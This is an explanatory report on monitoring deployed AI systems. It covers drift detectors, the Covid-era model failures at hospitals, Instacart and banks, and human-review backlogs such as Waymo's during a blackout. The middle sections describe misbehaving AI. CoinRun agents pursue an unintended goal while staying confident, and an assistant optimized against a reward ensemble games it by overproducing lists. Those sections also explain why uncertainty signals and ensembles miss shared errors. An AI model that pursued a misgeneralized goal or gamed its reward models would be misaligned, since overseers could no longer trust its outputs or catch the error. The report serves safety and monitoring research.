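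A fixed baseline can therefore miss a crisis too, although few real crises would average out so neatly. The steady climb from the earlier example isn't in the table. With unlimited data in each window, all of these comparisons would detect it. In practice, detectors miss slow crises because the difference between two nearby windows is small compared with the noise or the alarm threshold.

Operators can also use these gaps in detection deliberately. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where demand changes between weekdays and weekends. Their monitor flagged weekends when it used one-day windows. Lengthening the windows to one week stopped this, and the monitor then mainly flagged the leak.

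### Would WATCH treat a slow crisis as mild?

WATCH, the monitor by Prinster and colleagues that adapts to mild shifts and alarms on harmful ones, goes further than ignoring a known cycle. It tries to work out whether a change in the inputs is enough to explain the model's recent errors:

1. When an outcome arrives, WATCH ranks the model's error on that case against its errors on a *calibration set* of earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely.
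2. Like the monitor by Zhou and colleagues, WATCH bets against that assumption and raises an alarm when its total winnings pass a limit.
3. A second test looks only at the inputs. When it detects a change, WATCH starts to *reweight* the calibration set to match the new inputs. If frail patients made up 10% of the old cases and make up 40% of the new ones, each old frail patient counts four times as much as before.
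4. If the reweighted errors look like the new ones, the winnings stay low and WATCH raises no alarm.

Reweighting fails when the same inputs start leading to different outcomes (concept shift), or when the new inputs have almost no counterpart in the old data. WATCH should raise an alarm in both cases. If the second test has found no change in the inputs, the likely cause is concept shift.

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on a US survey of medical spending, with a harmless shift after the 500th of 3,000 cases. A standard version without reweighting raised an alarm. WATCH raised no alarm, gave narrower prediction ranges, and kept the share that contained the true value at its 90% target. In a test with brightened photographs, the standard version raised an alarm at the mildest level, when more than half of the images were still unaltered. WATCH reacted to a medium level without raising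 an alarm, and raised one at the most severe level, when 30% of the images were unaltered.

It also detected concept shifts quickly. With the chance of ever giving a false alarm limited to 1%, its average delay was 116 cases on the medical data, compared with 537 for the error-tracking test by Podkopaev and Ramdas. On two other data sets, the delays were 190 against 603 and 173 against 803. The advantage shrank or vanished when both methods were allowed one false alarm every 20,000 cases on average. The delays were then 102 against 111 on the medical data and 156 against 154 on bike rentals.

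Whether WATCH would treat a slowly building crisis as mild depends on what is changing:

- *More patients of a familiar kind.* WATCH would probably adapt however large the increase became, as long as the old data contained enough similar patients. The model's predictions would remain sound while the hospital ran out of beds.
- *More patients of a rare kind.* WATCH could adapt for a while. But if patients over 90 went from 0.5% of cases to half of them, each old one would have to count 100 times, and a few individuals would dominate the comparison. An alarm would become much more likely.
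- *A slow concept shift.* Reweighting can't explain the new errors, so the evidence should build up.

WATCH can add new cases to its calibration set until it starts to adapt, then stops so that later changes don't gradually become part of the baseline. A slow concept shift that left the inputs unchanged might never trigger adaptation, and some of the new errors would then enter the calibration set. The medical test introduced its shift all at once, so it provides little evidence of how much this would delay an alarm.

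### Keeping both baselines

The argument for moving baselines is that fixed ones keep raising alarms about familiar conditions. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* gives the example of a model that identifies animals in photographs. The model's training data include both day and night, so a batch of only night images always differs from the baseline, and a strict test would raise an alarm at every step.

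Permanent harmless changes cause the same trouble. Suppose a new thermometer shifts a hospital's readings by 0.5 standard deviations. With hourly data and a fixed baseline, a cumulative-sum test that restarts after each alarm would sound about every three days for as long as the hospital used the thermometer. If 100 of the hospital's 1,000 monitors had a harmless shift of this size, even the stricter thresholds for large numbers of monitors would produce about 19 stale alarms a day, and staff would soon stop reading them.

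Operators can reduce unwanted alarms by declaring which changes are acceptable. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* describes a method that raises an alarm only for differences that a chosen variable can't explain. A skin clinic could choose age, because older and younger patients tend to come at different times of day. This would remove many unwanted alarms, but the clinic would also get no alarm if a disaster sent it hundreds of elderly patients.

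Another option is to run a fixed baseline and a moving one side by side. Hinder and colleagues showed that a combination of detectors can miss only the changes that all of them miss. The baselines should differ in length, since the repeating pattern in their tests escaped both the sliding windows and the shorter fixed baseline. Splitting the false alarm budget between two monitors adds little delay, about six observations for a shift of 0.5.

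The moving baseline could trigger immediate alarms for sudden changes, while staff review the gap from the fixed baseline once a month. For the signal that climbs by 0.05 a day, that gap would be 1.5 after one month and 3 after two. Staff could also be required to check how far each new baseline is from the original before approving it, so that a long series of small updates couldn't go unnoticed. They would still have to find out whether a gap of 3 came from a new disease or from a change in equipment, such as a different thermometer.

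## Whether an agent pursuing the wrong goal would look uncertain

Drift monitors look for changed data or a rise in errors. An agent can also stay competent in new conditions while pursuing a goal its designers did not intend, which researchers call *goal misgeneralization*. In experiments with a simple video game, an agent with the wrong goal showed little uncertainty until it had missed the intended one. Having the agent ask for help at random worked at least as well as having it ask when it seemed uncertain.

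### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries actions and adjusts itself to repeat the ones that lead to reward. The only reward was 10 points for the coin, which always lay next to a wall at the right end.

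Then the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, and the agent had apparently learned to go right.

An agent that dies or gets stuck in new conditions has a capability failure rather than a wrong goal, and such failures are usually obvious. Langosco and colleagues consider a wrong goal potentially more dangerous because the agent can use its skills to bring about much worse outcomes.

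An agent can also have a fair success rate while pursuing the wrong goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, a similar agent got the coin in 59% of the new levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%, so the trained agent may have collected most of its coins only because they were in its way.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) automates the search for useful levels by repeatedly looking for ones where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have earned. Both remedies require training levels where the two goals lead to different behavior, and a crisis may be the first situation where they do. For example, an agent that assigns hospital beds might learn to keep every bed full because that also treats the most patients on ordinary days, even though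 the hospital needs empty beds after an earthquake.

### Doubt about actions and doubt about goals

The CoinRun agent gives each possible action a probability. A high probability means that the action fits what the agent learned to do, which says nothing about whether it learned the right thing. To flag a possible wrong goal, an agent would have to weigh the different goals that its training allows:

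$$P(\text{action is right}\mid s)=\sum_g P(g\mid\text{training})\,P(\text{action is best}\mid s,g)$$

Here $s$ is the situation and $g$ is a possible goal. Suppose "go right" and "get the coin" each have a weight of 0.5. In a training level, running right is the best action with probability 0.97 under either goal, so the weighted average is also 0.97. If the coin is on a ledge behind the character, that probability is still 0.97 under "go right" but only 0.05 under "get the coin". The average falls to 0.51, which would be a good reason for the agent to ask for help. An agent that had learned only to go right would still be 97% confident.

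More training on the same levels wouldn't show which goal is right, because both predict the rewards equally well. Even perfect labels may not reveal it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent that checks computer code and always receives correct labels in training. It might learn to predict the correct label, or the label that a human engineer would give. These labels differ only when the code deceives the engineer.

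*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) suggests representing all the functions that fit the training data and deferring to humans where those functions disagree. In principle, this would make doubt about the goal visible. But a huge number of goals can fit the same training data, including "run toward a tall wall" in CoinRun. If the agent deferred whenever any two of them disagreed, it would ask for help constantly, so someone has to decide which goals are plausible enough to count.

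An agent trained in the ordinary way tends to learn one goal and give no sign that it could have learned another. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, although its training gave no indication of whether color or shape mattered.

### Asking for help too late

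In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a CoinRun agent with the wrong goal would ask for help at the right time. They trained one agent on levels with the coin always at the end, and a second, the "expert", on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 random-coin levels, and at every step it could ask the expert which action to take.

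Five signals came from the scores the agent gave its possible actions, such as the probability of the top action or how evenly the probability was spread. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds using the training levels. With a threshold at the 20th percentile, for instance, the agent asked for help whenever its confidence was lower than in 80% of training steps.

The agent collected more coins with each of the five signals than with no help. But it asked for help most often at the right-hand wall, where the coin used to be, and rarely when it came across the coin. By the time it reached the wall, it had usually made the mistake that the help was supposed to prevent.

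The agent's overall confidence hardly changed either. A threshold at the 20th percentile produced requests on very nearly 20% of steps in the new levels, and other thresholds followed the same pattern. A drift monitor on the agent's confidence would therefore have detected almost no change.

Asking at random steps worked significantly better than any of the five signals, probably because it spread the requests over the whole level. If an agent asks on a random 10% of steps, it has an 88% chance of asking at least once in the first 20.

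Trinh and colleagues also tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns a compact region for familiar inputs and flags inputs outside it. On the raw screen images, it barely outperformed the five confidence signals, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. On the agent's internal representation of the screen, it did about as well as random requests, but its requests had no apparent connection to the coin.

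Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the random-coin levels to decide when the expert should take over. Both did far better than every other method and better than the expert playing alone, which shows that better timing was possible.

| What the controller reads | Requests when the coin is present | Requests when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's internal representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

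The controller that read the screen learned to ask for help when the coin appeared. The other asked near ledges, where coins often lay, even when there was no coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal representation leaves out the coin because the agent never needed to notice it in training. The evidence is indirect, but if they are right, no threshold on that representation could flag a misplaced coin. Monitoring the agent from outside, as Feng and colleagues' detectors do with conversations, avoids this problem but might still miss the error, because a character running skillfully to the right looks much as it did in training.

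These controllers trained on the conditions that were supposed to surprise them, which is impossible before a real crisis. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) looked for methods that don't need such training. They compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. Many of the new conditions were harder or looked different but did not necessarily separate two goals, so this was a broader test of when to ask for help.

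No method was best in more than three environments, and random requests again beat more sophisticated methods in several. Simple confidence scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. Danesh and colleagues then trained controllers on the new conditions. In 15 environments, controllers given the raw observations did better than those given only the agent's internal signals. They concluded that an agent trained only to work alone does not acquire uncertainty information that is easy to use.

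Testing the candidate thresholds in the real new conditions, with the real expert, made little difference in most environments, so badly chosen thresholds were not the main problem. Replacing the method with a controller trained on those conditions greatly improved results in 10 environments.

### What the guarantees require

In their theoretical work, Plaut and colleagues are more optimistic about asking for help. Their agent doesn't have to infer a goal from rewards, because it learns from what a mentor does. It picks a provisional action, then finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If even that situation is too different from the present one, the agent asks for help.

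This is safe only if an action that the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption *local generalization*:

$$\bigl|\mu(s,\pi(s))-\mu(s,\pi(s'))\bigr|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

Here $\mu(s,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, $\pi(s)$ is the mentor's action in $s$, and $\lVert s-s'\rVert$ is the distance between situations $s$ and $s'$. The constant $L$ limits how quickly safety can fall as situations become less alike.

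CoinRun shows how much the guarantee depends on the way distance is measured. Suppose missing the coin counts as a catastrophe, and the mentor ran right in a level with the coin at the end. In a new level with the coin on a ledge behind the character, running right lowers the chance of success from 1 to 0. If the two situations are only 0.01 apart, $L$ must be at least 100, and the guaranteed limit on the agent's extra risk grows in proportion to $L$. If the distance ignores the coin, the situations are 0 apart and no value of $L$ is large enough.

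Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that computing these distances perfectly is like having a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which is still a major open problem. They say their algorithm is not ready for practical use and that a mentor may not always be available.

Their negative result shows why an agent can't safely ask its mentor for help less and less often in every environment. The proof divides situations into many small regions, and knowing the right action in one doesn't help in the others. An agent that has asked in only a few regions has to guess in the rest. With 1,000 regions and $L = 1$, each guess carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 8,000. Over 10,000 steps, the chance of catastrophe is about 71%, and over 100,000 steps, catastrophe is almost certain. The guarantee avoids this by assuming that the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn.

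### Reward models that agree on the wrong answer

Another way to represent doubt about a goal is to train several models of it. Developers of language models often train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. An operator could train several reward models on the same choices, each a guess at what people want, and treat disagreement among them as a warning, much as disagreement in an ensemble of classifiers can reveal doubt about a label.

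In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds for each task and model size. On familiar data, they were almost equally accurate. The largest models that judged summaries averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different seeds in their initial, general training had to pick the best of 16 new summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time, which revealed an ambiguity that their accuracy scores had not shown.

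Combining the models also helped. A larger reward model rated summaries picked by an ensemble of five above the original language model's summaries 90% of the time, and summaries picked by a single model 85.3% of the time. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) found a stronger effect in one small simulated environment. Single reward models sometimes gave unjustifiably high scores to unfamiliar situations, and averaging five models eliminated the resulting failures.

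Averaging the models in an ensemble doesn't remove an error they all share. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to score well with an ensemble, the proportion of its answers written as lists rose to roughly 50%. In the human data, about 8% of answers were lists, and people had chosen them no more often than they rejected them. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but can underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may go wrong in the same way. Data from a crisis can also be far from the training data.

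Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that disagreement between models cannot reveal an error they all share. If five models all give an answer 8 out of 10, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3 and all five are overrating it by 5 points. The scores are the same either way, so telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

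Adding models with correlated errors to an ensemble helps little, for the same reason that pooling Sanderink's stocks helped little. Four models in Afrin and Shihab's tests were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56 if their errors are equally variable. At that correlation, even a thousand models would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Ensembles still helped somewhat. On school math problems, five models together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average.

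An ensemble of CoinRun agents might not reveal the wrong goal either. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents from several random seeds and saw the same behavior each time, so the agents would probably all run past the coin.

### Language-model agents that can ask what was meant

A language-model agent can ask its user which goal was intended. Researchers test this by removing information from a task and giving the agent a way to question a simulated user, as in *LHAW* (2026). *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) used tasks from that collection to see how often three models asked without prompting, with 100 sessions for each model:

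| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may ask more often or sooner.

Telling a model to ask questions may not be enough. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The researchers therefore used two training rewards. One rewards the model for asking when a request is ambiguous and answering when it isn't. The other measures how much the user's reply raises the log-probability of the correct answer. A reply that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 gives a reward of $\log 4\approx1.39$, and a useless reply gives about zero.

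Training can also reduce the number of questions people have to answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask questions about software tasks, and the model matched GPT-5's performance with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. But good results in one system may not carry over to another. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents on 48 tasks with missing or ambiguous information, and found that the same change to the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools, could raise one model's success rate and lower another's.

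All these tests use requests with missing details. In a crisis, the request may be complete even though circumstances have changed, as with the question about a pharmacy's closing time. An agent that looks only for missing details has no reason to ask about the change. An agent that first asks halfway through a job may ask too late.

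## What monitoring caught in the 2020 pandemic

Most of the tests described so far used simulated changes or old benchmark data. In the spring of 2020, the Covid pandemic changed the inputs of many working models within weeks, and often what those inputs meant. It is the largest natural test so far of deployed AI systems and their alarms. Nurses alerted one hospital system to a problem, and a grocery delivery company detected one through a performance metric. Most of the other evidence comes from researchers who ran monitors on stored data afterward.

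### Sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals

The University of Michigan switched off the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial product, in April 2020. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts in four US health systems, including Michigan's, from November 2019 to April 2020. They counted at most one alert per patient per day and aligned the hospitals' data by the date of each hospital's first Covid case.

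| Week beginning | Patients | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first and fifth rows, the number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%. Three to four weeks after its first Covid admission, Michigan paused the alerts because nurses had reported that there were too many. Karandeep Singh, one of Wong's co-authors, said in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the nurses had described alert levels that "felt untenable".

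The extra alerts may have been false alarms, triggered by Covid patients whose symptoms resembled sepsis and whose disease was absent from the model's training data. But the hospitals had also cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more likely to need an alert. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their data cannot show how much each factor contributed.

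The cancellations alone can't explain the rise. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts, spread over the remaining 6,634 patients, would come to 14%, not 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from patients who were sicker than before. Even if those alerts were correct, they may have been of little use, because hospitals had designed their responses around bacterial sepsis.

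A simple weekly chart of the share of patients with an alert could have flagged the change before Michigan's pause. In the eight weeks before the first case, that share averaged 9.0%, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. In the week that began seven days after the first case, it was 10.6%, more than three standard deviations above that average, so someone who checked the chart every week would have had a warning two weeks after the first case. A chart of the number of alerts would have taken two weeks longer to cross the same limit, because the fall in patients masked the rise in alerts per patient.

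That calculation uses a short baseline and the total for all 24 hospitals. A single hospital's numbers would be noisier, and Wong and colleagues found that the share rose at most larger hospitals but varied more among smaller ones. The chart would have given Michigan a reason to check a sample of the alerts before the nurses were overwhelmed, but it wouldn't have shown whether the alerts were wrong.

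### Groceries that were no longer on the shelf

Instacart, a US grocery delivery company, uses a model to predict whether a store will have an item when a shopper goes to fetch it. In March 2020, customers began stockpiling toilet paper, hand sanitizer, eggs and other goods. According to *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020), a metric the company used to evaluate the model fell from 93% to 61%, starting in mid-March, which alerted the engineers to a problem.

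Instacart had two advantages over a hospital or a lender. Its shoppers mark each item "found" or "not found", so the company soon learns whether a prediction was right. The drop was also very large. If the metric is the share of predictions that were correct, the typical number of errors in a random 20 items rose from one or two to about eight.

Repairing the model took much longer than noticing the problem. The engineers had trained it on several weeks of data, most of it from before toilet paper became hard to find. They cut this to no more than the last ten days and updated the predictions every hour instead of every three hours. By June the metric had recovered only to about 85%.

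Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*, an interview with its technology chief, Mark Schaaf, gives slightly different details. Schaaf said nearly 30% fewer ordered items were being found at the beginning of March, and he described training windows of a week or even three days. The company also built a tool for stores to report their purchase limits, which gave it information it could not get from past sales.

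As another fix, Instacart hid out-of-stock items from search results, which could have made later errors harder to see. If the model wrongly predicts that a store has no yeast, nobody will order any and the error will go unrecorded, just as a lender's error does when it wrongly rejects an applicant.

### Banks and card payments

The Bank of England surveyed banks in August 2020 about their use of machine learning. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports that around 35% of the banks said the pandemic had made their models perform worse. The paper suggests that rising unemployment and paused mortgage payments were the likely cause, and that both machine learning and traditional models needed recalibration.

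The sample was only 26 banks, so 35% of them is about nine, but according to the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), the 26 held around 88% of all UK bank assets. The answers distinguish only between small and large effects, and don't show whether a monitor, an employee or a customer noticed the problem first.

Some of the other 65% could have had failing models and reported no change because they lacked good monitors. August was also early to judge models by loan defaults. With the 120-day delay in the earlier lending example, a loan made on April 1 could not count as a default until July 30. The Bank of England concluded that banks needed more continuous monitoring, rather than relying on one-off validation.

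American Express avoided a similar problem because it had not yet released its model. New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* (2022) describes the company's new fraud detector, which performed 30% better than the older ones. In March 2020, cardholders started placing larger orders and buying more online, which can look like fraud. A pre-release test showed that the new detector would raise far too many alerts, and the company delayed the release by nearly a year.

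### Monitors replayed on hospital records

Researchers can also run a monitor on stored records from 2020 to see what it would have detected. These replays are weaker evidence than a live alarm, because a failure has no consequences and the researchers already know when the crisis began. But they let researchers compare the alarm with the model's actual accuracy.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. The model checked for 14 kinds of finding, and the drift detector combined a numerical summary of each image with the model's outputs. The detector compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from a later one, with a 30-day gap between the two periods. When too few people came in for X-rays, the comparison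 was delayed until there were enough images.

The detector responded, after a delay, to the arrival of Covid and to the end of the first wave. The model's accuracy, measured by AUROC averaged over the 14 findings, stayed roughly level throughout.

The AUROC does not establish that this was a false alarm. It measures how well the model detected 14 findings, which may not cover everything the hospital cares about, and Covid was not one of them. The model could score well by correctly marking a cloudy lung as cloudy, without giving any sign that a new disease was the cause. An average over 14 findings can also hide a fall in one of them. The "true" labels came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can distort such labels too.

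The hospital did not need the detector to know that something had happened, because Kore and colleagues say that both the new pattern in the lungs and the fall in the number of other patients were obvious to radiologists. The detector would have been more useful for subtle changes, but it had more difficulty detecting those. In a separate experiment, the researchers increased the share of men among the patients. With 500 images, the detector never reached the usual threshold for significance, even when half of the new sample was drawn from men alone. With 4,000 images, which a small hospital could take months to collect, it reached the threshold once 40% of the sample came from men alone.

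Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, trained a model to predict which emergency patients at Southampton General Hospital in England would need to be admitted. Its AUROC was 0.856 before the pandemic and 0.826 during it. In the first few weeks of March 2020 the AUROC showed no statistically significant drop, but the patients had already changed. Fewer people were walking in, and those who came were older and more likely to need admission. A monitor on the model's inputs could therefore have raised an alarm before a monitor on its accuracy.

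Another measure of the model's performance, average precision, *improved* during the pandemic. Precision is the share of predicted admissions that are correct, and it rises when more patients need admission, even if the model gets worse. Suppose that the model catches 75% of patients who need a bed and wrongly flags 20% of the others. If 30% of patients need a bed, its precision is 62%. If the share of patients who need a bed rises to 45% and the model starts to flag 25% of the others, precision goes up to 71%:

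$$\frac{0.75\times0.45}{0.75\times0.45+0.25\times0.55}\approx0.71$$

The reverse happened with a rarer outcome, death after surgery, which occurs in about 1% of patients. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* tested models that predict these deaths. In the first wave, the trade-off between precision and the share of deaths caught got drastically worse, while the AUROC of one type of model barely changed. The study covered a single hospital and relatively few pandemic patients. Still, an operator who tracked only that model's AUROC would have missed the change, and one who tracked only precision in Southampton would have seen an improvement.

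Duckworth and colleagues suggest tracking how much each input contributes to the model's predictions. Breathing rate's contribution peaked in March 2020, when Covid arrived. It had also peaked the previous December, perhaps because of the flu season, so a hospital that used this measure to trigger an alarm should expect an alarm most winters.

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested a drift monitor on past records from seven Toronto hospitals, using a model that predicts whether a patient will die within two weeks. The monitor used only the model's predictions, so it did not need to know which patients had died. It found no shift between the pandemic period as a whole and earlier data, but it flagged April 2020, the time of the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown, when it checked the same records with a moving 14-day window. A hospital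 that reviewed its data every six months could have missed a change that lasted a few weeks.

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a model to rank more than five million patients by their risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. Unlike the models in the other replays, this one was in national use in 2020. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) found no significant change in its performance between 2016 and 2018. Between the December 2019 and December 2020 scores, the precision of its high-risk group, the top tenth of patients, fell from 15.7% to 14.3%, which meant about 7,100 more false positives. The analysis that found this drop began in January 2023.

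The pandemic may explain only part of the fall in precision. Precision works out at about 18.4% for the December 2018 scores, so the larger fall came between the 2018 and 2019 scores, and outcomes for the 2019 group ran only to March 2020. The model kept ranking patients about as well as before. Patients in the top tenth were about 4.7 times as likely as the average patient to go into hospital or die on the 2018 scores, 5.0 times on the 2019 scores and 4.8 times on the 2020 scores. Precision fell mainly because the outcome became less common, dropping from 3.9% to 3.0% of patients, while the model still flagged one patient in ten.

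### Whether hospitals monitor models better now

More hospitals report some form of monitoring, but the surveys don't show how good it is. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a national survey of US hospitals. Of those that used predictive AI in 2024, 79% said they evaluated or monitored at least some models after introducing them, and 58% did so for all or most of them. Another 18% didn't know. The 2023 survey didn't ask this question, so the change from 2023 can't be measured. The share that checked all or most models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%.

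"Evaluated or monitored" could mean a daily automatic check or a yearly review. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, a systematic review from October 2026, reports that 58.1% of hospitals had monitoring in 2024 and that most of these lacked continuous drift detection. The 58.1% is close to Chang and colleagues' figure for all or most models. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, from September 2026, found only a few recent reports of monitoring in real operation.

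One of the more detailed accounts comes from the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 radiology algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. The team had been releasing algorithms since 2019 but did not begin monitoring them in earnest until the spring of 2024.

Its software worked well for detecting when an algorithm had stopped. For two algorithms, the weekly number of runs fell to zero, and both a weekly email and a control chart showed this. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the scans no longer reached the algorithm. In the other, a change in the hospital's computer systems had cut the connection.

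If an algorithm runs normally but outlines the wrong part of an image, the software records a success. Cook and colleagues say that a person has to find such errors, and usually reports them in a support ticket. Staff also documented many of the crashes of an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck. They had good reason to notice these crashes, because a case took them a median of 44 minutes without the algorithm, compared with 19 minutes with it.

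The Mayo system tracks scanner settings and patient demographics and alerts the team to values outside the range seen before. It might therefore flag a new epidemic, but staff would still need to know how to respond. According to *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026), current healthcare guidance requires monitoring to be tied to a response declared in advance.

Meanwhile, hospitals have added many systems that are harder to check. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. The most common use was writing notes from recordings of patients' visits. No later event shows whether a note left something out, whereas hospitals can check a sepsis prediction against whether the patient developed sepsis.

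### Who gave the first warning

Five of these cases from 2020 involve systems that organizations were using or about to release.

| System | First known warning | When | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts, University of Michigan | Nurses | Within 3–4 weeks of the first Covid admission | Alerts paused |
| Item availability, Instacart | Performance metric | March 2020 | Retraining on recent data |
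| New fraud detector, American Express | Test before release | Before release | Release delayed by nearly a year |
| Models at about nine UK banks | Unknown | By August 2020 | Recalibration |
| Risk scores, Veterans Health Administration | Researchers | Analysis from 2023 | Published study |

Software gave the first warning in one of the five cases, at Instacart. People gave it in two, although the researchers who studied the veterans' scores were years too late to help anyone in 2020. American Express's warning came from a check that people had planned in advance, and the banks' answers don't show whether software or people noticed first. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate, and they are not a random sample, since they exclude any model that failed without anyone noticing.

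None of the known first warnings came from an out-of-distribution detector or a drift monitor on the inputs. Instacart's metric counted real errors, American Express counted the alerts its detector would have raised, and Michigan's nurses reacted to the number of alerts they had to answer. The replays suggest that monitors on inputs or outputs could have detected the pandemic in several hospitals, sometimes before accuracy fell. But staff on those wards would almost certainly have noticed the same change themselves.

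## When every system asks for human help at once

An alarm that hands a decision to a person works only if that person has time to make it. During the San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025, Waymo's robotaxis got through thousands of dark traffic signals, but they sent so many confirmation requests that the company's staff fell behind. Human review can also fail because reviewers are absent, as in content moderation in 2020, or because they approve nearly everything, as with AI coding agents in 2026.

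### The San Francisco blackout

A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes it also asks a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and then it waits for the answer. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gave this timeline:

- **By noon**, some signals had gone dark. The cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours.
- **Around 3 PM**, Waymo began recalling cars because its own facilities had lost power.
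- **Around 5 PM**, confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume, and answers took longer.
- **Around 5:55 PM**, Waymo suspended its ride service.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. The company had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution". They had worked in smaller outages, but they created a backlog when a large part of the fleet needed them in the same hour.

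Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help, or about two per vehicle. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes cars stuck in traffic or behind other stopped vehicles, so some stops had nothing to do with dark signals. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of the 7,000 crossings would have happened without such a stop.

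The city's account is harsher. SFCTA reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals fits Waymo's, since 63 is just under 4% of 1,593. At least three robotaxis got in the way of emergency services, including the one that held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and others that blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Officials also had trouble reaching Waymo, which once took almost an hour to respond.

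In its filing, Waymo mentions two cars that first responders had to move, but declines to speculate about how the stops affected the responders' work. The two accounts are compatible, because a car that later drove on can still have blocked a fire engine while it was stopped, and the total doesn't show which stops did.

### How a queue forms

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of February 17, 2026, about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The agents answer requests rather than watch the cars, and a car can reject their advice.

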